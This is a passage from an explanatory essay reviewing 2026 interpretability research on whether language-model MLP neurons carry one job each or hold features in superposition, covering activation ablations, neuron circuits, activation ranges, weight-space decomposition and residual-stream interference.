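Earlier figures were far lower. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and the median neuron in that year's one-layer study scored 0 out of 14. But these studies measured how interpretable neurons were, not how many jobs each had. To pass the OpenAI test, a neuron needed a short explanation that accounted for more than half of the variance in its activations, including weak ones. Some of the increase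 since then must come from better tools and different models, and some from asking a different question.

Cammarata warns that the estimate is imprecise. It depends on the layer, on how weak an activation the auditor considers, and on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons showed no arbitrary mixture in their strong activations.

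### Switching off the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), the technical companion to the essay, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. It looks for three signs that neurons are the wrong unit: having no identifiable role of their own, firing strongly on a wide range of unrelated inputs, or firing in ways that no description predicts.

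In the first experiment, zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, either positive ones above the 97th percentile or negative ones below the 3rd.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons made a given neuron fire and which later parts of the model used its output. They grouped firings with similar circuits and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode with nearly all the causal effect. A few had several, and they accept that some neurons are polysemantic. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes.

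For the third experiment, AI agents investigated neurons and wrote a description of each. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations from the description. Using these in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, relative to the most that any repair could achieve.
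- The descriptions helped to produce text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

A neuron can have a second meaning and still reach the 95% figure. Suppose half the passages activate the neuron, half are random, and the description covers only the concept behind 90% of the activating passages. A judge using that description will miss the other 10% and correctly reject nearly all the random text, for an accuracy of about 95%. Random text is easy to reject because it seldom mentions either concept. The simulation is a harder test because it also requires predicting how strongly the neuron fires on each token.

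### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Most studies label a neuron by the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what a neuron contributes. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it adds "John" to the residual stream. An automated description based on the activating texts doesn't mention the name.

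This neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs but has one job if we go by its output. We saw the same distinction in neurons that respond to both meanings of "bank", except that here the shared word is one the model is about to produce.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. Whether this is evidence against superposition depends on which concepts were counted. A neuron's output vector changes only in strength and sign. If the vector for one sign contained both "cat" and "car", the neuron would add both whenever it fired with that sign, and "car" would be interference in a text about cats. A low rate is evidence against superposition if the count includes this interference. If the count includes only concepts that fit the text, a low rate is expected with or without superposition, because cats and cars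 seldom come up together.

The measurement also depends on the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read the output vectors. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, so it could miss a second meaning that has no convenient word. The lens also averages the effects of small changes over many positions in a text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average.

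The output vectors are useful in practice, which suggests that interpretations of them are often correct. Shone and Dunlap found that steering models with single neurons worked about as well as trained methods. For detecting harmful text, the neurons did better than keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

### Small circuits made of neurons

If neurons were too entangled to use, explaining a model's behavior should take many more neurons than SAE latents. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). Llama 3.1 8B had to continue phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", which needs a singular verb. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of phrases that differed in grammatical number, ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the choice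 of verb, and kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit.

They scored a circuit by replacing the activations of all other neurons with their averages. If m is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb to the incorrect one, then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every neuron has its average value. If the preference is 5 for the whole model, 1 for nothing and 4.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. A second score replaces the circuit's own activations and leaves the others alone, and should be close to zero if the circuit contains everything that matters.

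On held-out phrases, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller for the same quality. Earlier comparisons had favored latents partly because researchers used the outputs of MLP layers, which belong to the residual stream and have no privileged basis. Using the neurons' own activations made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with latents.

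These results show that researchers can find a small circuit without an SAE. They don't show that each of the 200 neurons has only one job, because a neuron that helps choose a plural verb here could do something unrelated in a recipe. In the circuits that Hänni and colleagues designed by hand, each logical combination also involved a small number of neurons, but each of those neurons served many other combinations.

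### Different meanings at different strengths

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that even the neurons most important for a concept consistently responded to other concepts too. But the strength of a neuron's activation tended to differ by concept, and each concept's activations formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution that overlapped little with the others. Changing only the activations in one concept's range affected that concept and damaged others much less than switching off the whole neuron did.

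Suppose a neuron's activation is usually near 2 for sports news and near 5 for business news. These ranges could arise whether the neuron represents two features with different weights, as superposition allows, or has one graded job, such as detecting talk of money, which is more common in business news.

A code based on ranges also works only if concepts rarely occur together. If a text about a football club's finances activates both features, their contributions add up to 7, which belongs to neither range. This problem could appear only in texts that belong to two categories at once, so comparing texts from separate categories can't reveal it. Mixed texts would also help tell the explanations apart, because a neuron with one graded job should give them a value between 2 and 5 rather than 7.

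### Several meanings in the weights

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, looked for multiple meanings in individual neurons without running any text through the model. Their method, ROTATE, starts by calculating how much one of a neuron's weight vectors favors each token in the vocabulary. A vector with a single clear meaning should strongly favor a few related tokens and hardly affect the rest, which gives its scores a high kurtosis. Neurons that other researchers had identified as representing one concept typically had a higher kurtosis than 90–95% of random neurons from the same layers.

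ROTATE then rotates w into a new vector v that minimizes

loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards a clear meaning, and the second keeps v close to the original weights. The researchers call each vector they find this way a vocabulary channel. After finding one, they hide its main tokens and search again, 50 times for each weight vector.

They applied this to 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. To check whether a channel described the neuron's real behavior, they had a language model write texts that matched the channel's description and texts that didn't. The score is the fraction of channels whose matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the other texts did.

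| Model and layer | ROTATE | Best SAE method | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

Removing a channel from the weights also suppressed the neuron's response to some inputs but not others. A neuron's weights therefore contain separable parts with different effects.

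ROTATE can find more channels in a neuron than the neuron has unrelated meanings. It hides the tokens it has already used, so each new channel must differ from the earlier ones, and it would divide a neuron for the Titanic into ships, ice and films if their tokens were distinct enough. Avrahamy and colleagues interpret low kurtosis as a sign of polysemanticity, but a neuron with one broad job could also have low kurtosis if it spread its effect over many tokens. Their results and those of Shone and Dunlap come partly from the same Llama model, and the two are compatible if most of a neuron's channels are related. Judges could test this by rating how closely related channels from the same neuron are, compared with channels from different neurons.

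### Which measurements separate the accounts

Cammarata disputes the claim that networks combine unrelated concepts because those concepts don't interfere. But that claim also predicts many of the findings used to support the view that neurons have one main job. If features are sparse, only a few are active on any token, so most neurons should be nearly inactive and a small circuit should be enough for one task. A neuron shared by two rare concepts would usually respond to only one of them at a time. A high share of neurons could even have one dominant mode, since many neurons in Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value networks had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others.

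The accounts differ more clearly on which concepts share a neuron. Suppose two concepts activate the same pole, and each appears in 1% of a million passages. If they were independent, we would expect them to appear together in 100 passages.

| Why the two concepts share a neuron | Passages with both |
|---|---|
| The network combined them because they don't interfere | Fewer than 100 |
| They started on the same neuron by accident | About 100 |
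| The neuron grew from one into the other | Many more than 100 |

The comparison has to use whole passages, because "DIY" and "do it yourself" never occupy the same token but do appear in the same articles. It also needs pairs that were not selected for being related, and it should include both poles of a neuron. Rare concepts would require a lot of text, since two concepts that each appear in one passage in 10,000 would appear together by chance in only one passage in 100 million.

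A high count would still be compatible with superposition. In the bag-of-words experiments, words from the same subjects had similar directions because their interference was helpful, and the network still stored far more words than it had dimensions. The result would rule out only the idea that neurons combine concepts because those concepts rarely occur together. Cammarata's evidence most directly challenges the idea that the grouping is arbitrary, which is a separate issue from how many features each neuron has.

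Neurons with one job each can coexist with superposition. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. If each fact used three neurons in a layer of 100, there would be 161,700 possible combinations. Every neuron could have a clear meaning, such as "soccer" or "Brazil", and the layer could still distinguish far more facts than it has neurons. The layer is in superposition if we count each fact as a feature with its own direction, but not if we count only the 100 general concepts.

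### How much depends on ignoring weak activations

The unexplained part of a neuron's behavior is concentrated in its weak activations. In the toy networks, the mixtures of features appeared there, so an audit of only strong activations leaves out the region where superposition is most visible. Tigges and colleagues have a good reason to leave it out, because the model relies on it much less. The argument then depends on whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small.

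One way to judge this is to ask how much less training would have produced the same loss. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, used that standard to criticize SAEs and estimated that inserting one into a model often wasted at least nine tenths of its training compute. As a rough illustration, suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is irreducible. A 2.9% rise adds 0.058, about a fifth of the reducible 0.3. If the reducible loss scales as compute to the power −0.15, close to what the Chinchilla models imply, the thinned model performs like one trained with about a third of the compute. The result is sensitive to the assumed losses, but it shows that a small percentage rise in loss can represent a considerable amount of learning.

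The figure also comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply from late November, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token. Larger models had to keep more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
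| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the difference is due to the architecture, because their model has a shared expert that runs on every token, and they left it untouched. Including the shared expert's neurons, they kept about 18% of the model's active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough.

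Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are. The router sends each expert only certain tokens, so a neuron that would respond to many things may receive only a few of them. In two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method, instead of the router, grouped the tokens. This concern may not apply to the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

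Even if every neuron had only one job, explaining a single prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model at this level of accuracy would require accounting for 286,000 activations. A narrow question, such as why the model chose a plural verb, might involve only a few hundred. These counts affect how useful neurons with one job would be, but they don't measure polysemanticity.

The choice of text matters as well. In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked whether the findings would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron with one job on ordinary text could have a second job in these cases, which are often the ones where people most want an explanation.

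### What counts as one concept

To count a neuron's jobs, an observer must decide which activations belong together, and that decision depends partly on what the observer knows. In a comment on *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a reader imagined a researcher who knows little thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks entropy. Its activation rises when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, and the researcher calls it polysemantic because they don't recognize that entropy increases in both cases.

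It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and see one job where a neuron has several, because a person or a language model can usually think of some category that includes all the activating texts. For example, "things with a shiny front" would cover both cars and some cats' eyes. Tigges and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping activations by the circuits around them instead of by topic, but they still have to decide how similar two circuits must be to belong in the same group.

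A control would help more than a better definition. Researchers could mix strong activations from two different neurons and ask the same judge whether the mixture has one main job. If the judge often said yes, the 90% estimate would partly reflect the judge's leniency. Tigges and colleagues use a related control that compares neurons with random directions. inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study of Cammarata's estimate.

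### What follows for the residual stream

Even if every neuron had exactly one job, the residual stream would probably be in superposition. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single layer has 14,336 neurons writing into a stream with 4,096 dimensions, and the whole model has 112 neurons per dimension. If those neurons add mostly different concepts, their output vectors must overlap, so neurons that each have a different job make superposition in the stream more likely.

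Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues for this position in well-trained models that use all their capacity. Linsefors reasons that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition in both places would create too much interference. Correcting the resulting errors would probably take more capacity than superposition in the neurons saved. Linsefors also cites a method that divides a model's weights into subcomponents, which found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there were neurons. If the method finds all of the subcomponents, this is evidence against the layers having more features than neurons.

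Overlap in the residual stream makes the connections between neurons harder to interpret. The direct connection from one neuron to a later one is the dot product of the vector the earlier neuron writes and the vector the later neuron reads. Even unrelated vectors are rarely at exact right angles, so nearly every neuron has a small connection to every later one. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines an interference weight as a connection that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. Turner, Wu and Batson point out that such connections would remain even if researchers had a perfect list of features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens because the features they linked were never active together.

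Circuit studies avoid some of this by measuring effects on particular inputs, where unused connections don't matter. But a circuit found on one set of sentences may not describe what the same neurons do on others. An account that holds for every input would have to separate the useful connections from the accidental ones. Turner and colleagues try to do this in a one-layer model by scoring each weight on how much it affects the output and whether that effect helps.

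Directions in the residual stream seem to keep their meaning across layers, which helps the case. When Shone and Dunlap moved the outputs of neurons to other layers, the outputs had roughly the same effect across most of the model. But a direction's meaning may also depend on its strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added to the activations. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered toward their own task, but their sum steered toward an unrelated one.

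This contradicts the idea that increasing a direction's strength gives more of the same concept, at least for some directions. Hewitt found these vectors by optimizing for the effect, so they show how the model can respond rather than how it normally represents anything. Hewitt replies that vectors from SAEs or averaged activations are no more natural. If ordinary text also produces directions whose meaning changes with strength, one label per direction would not be enough, just as one label per neuron is not enough for the activation ranges that Haider and colleagues describe.
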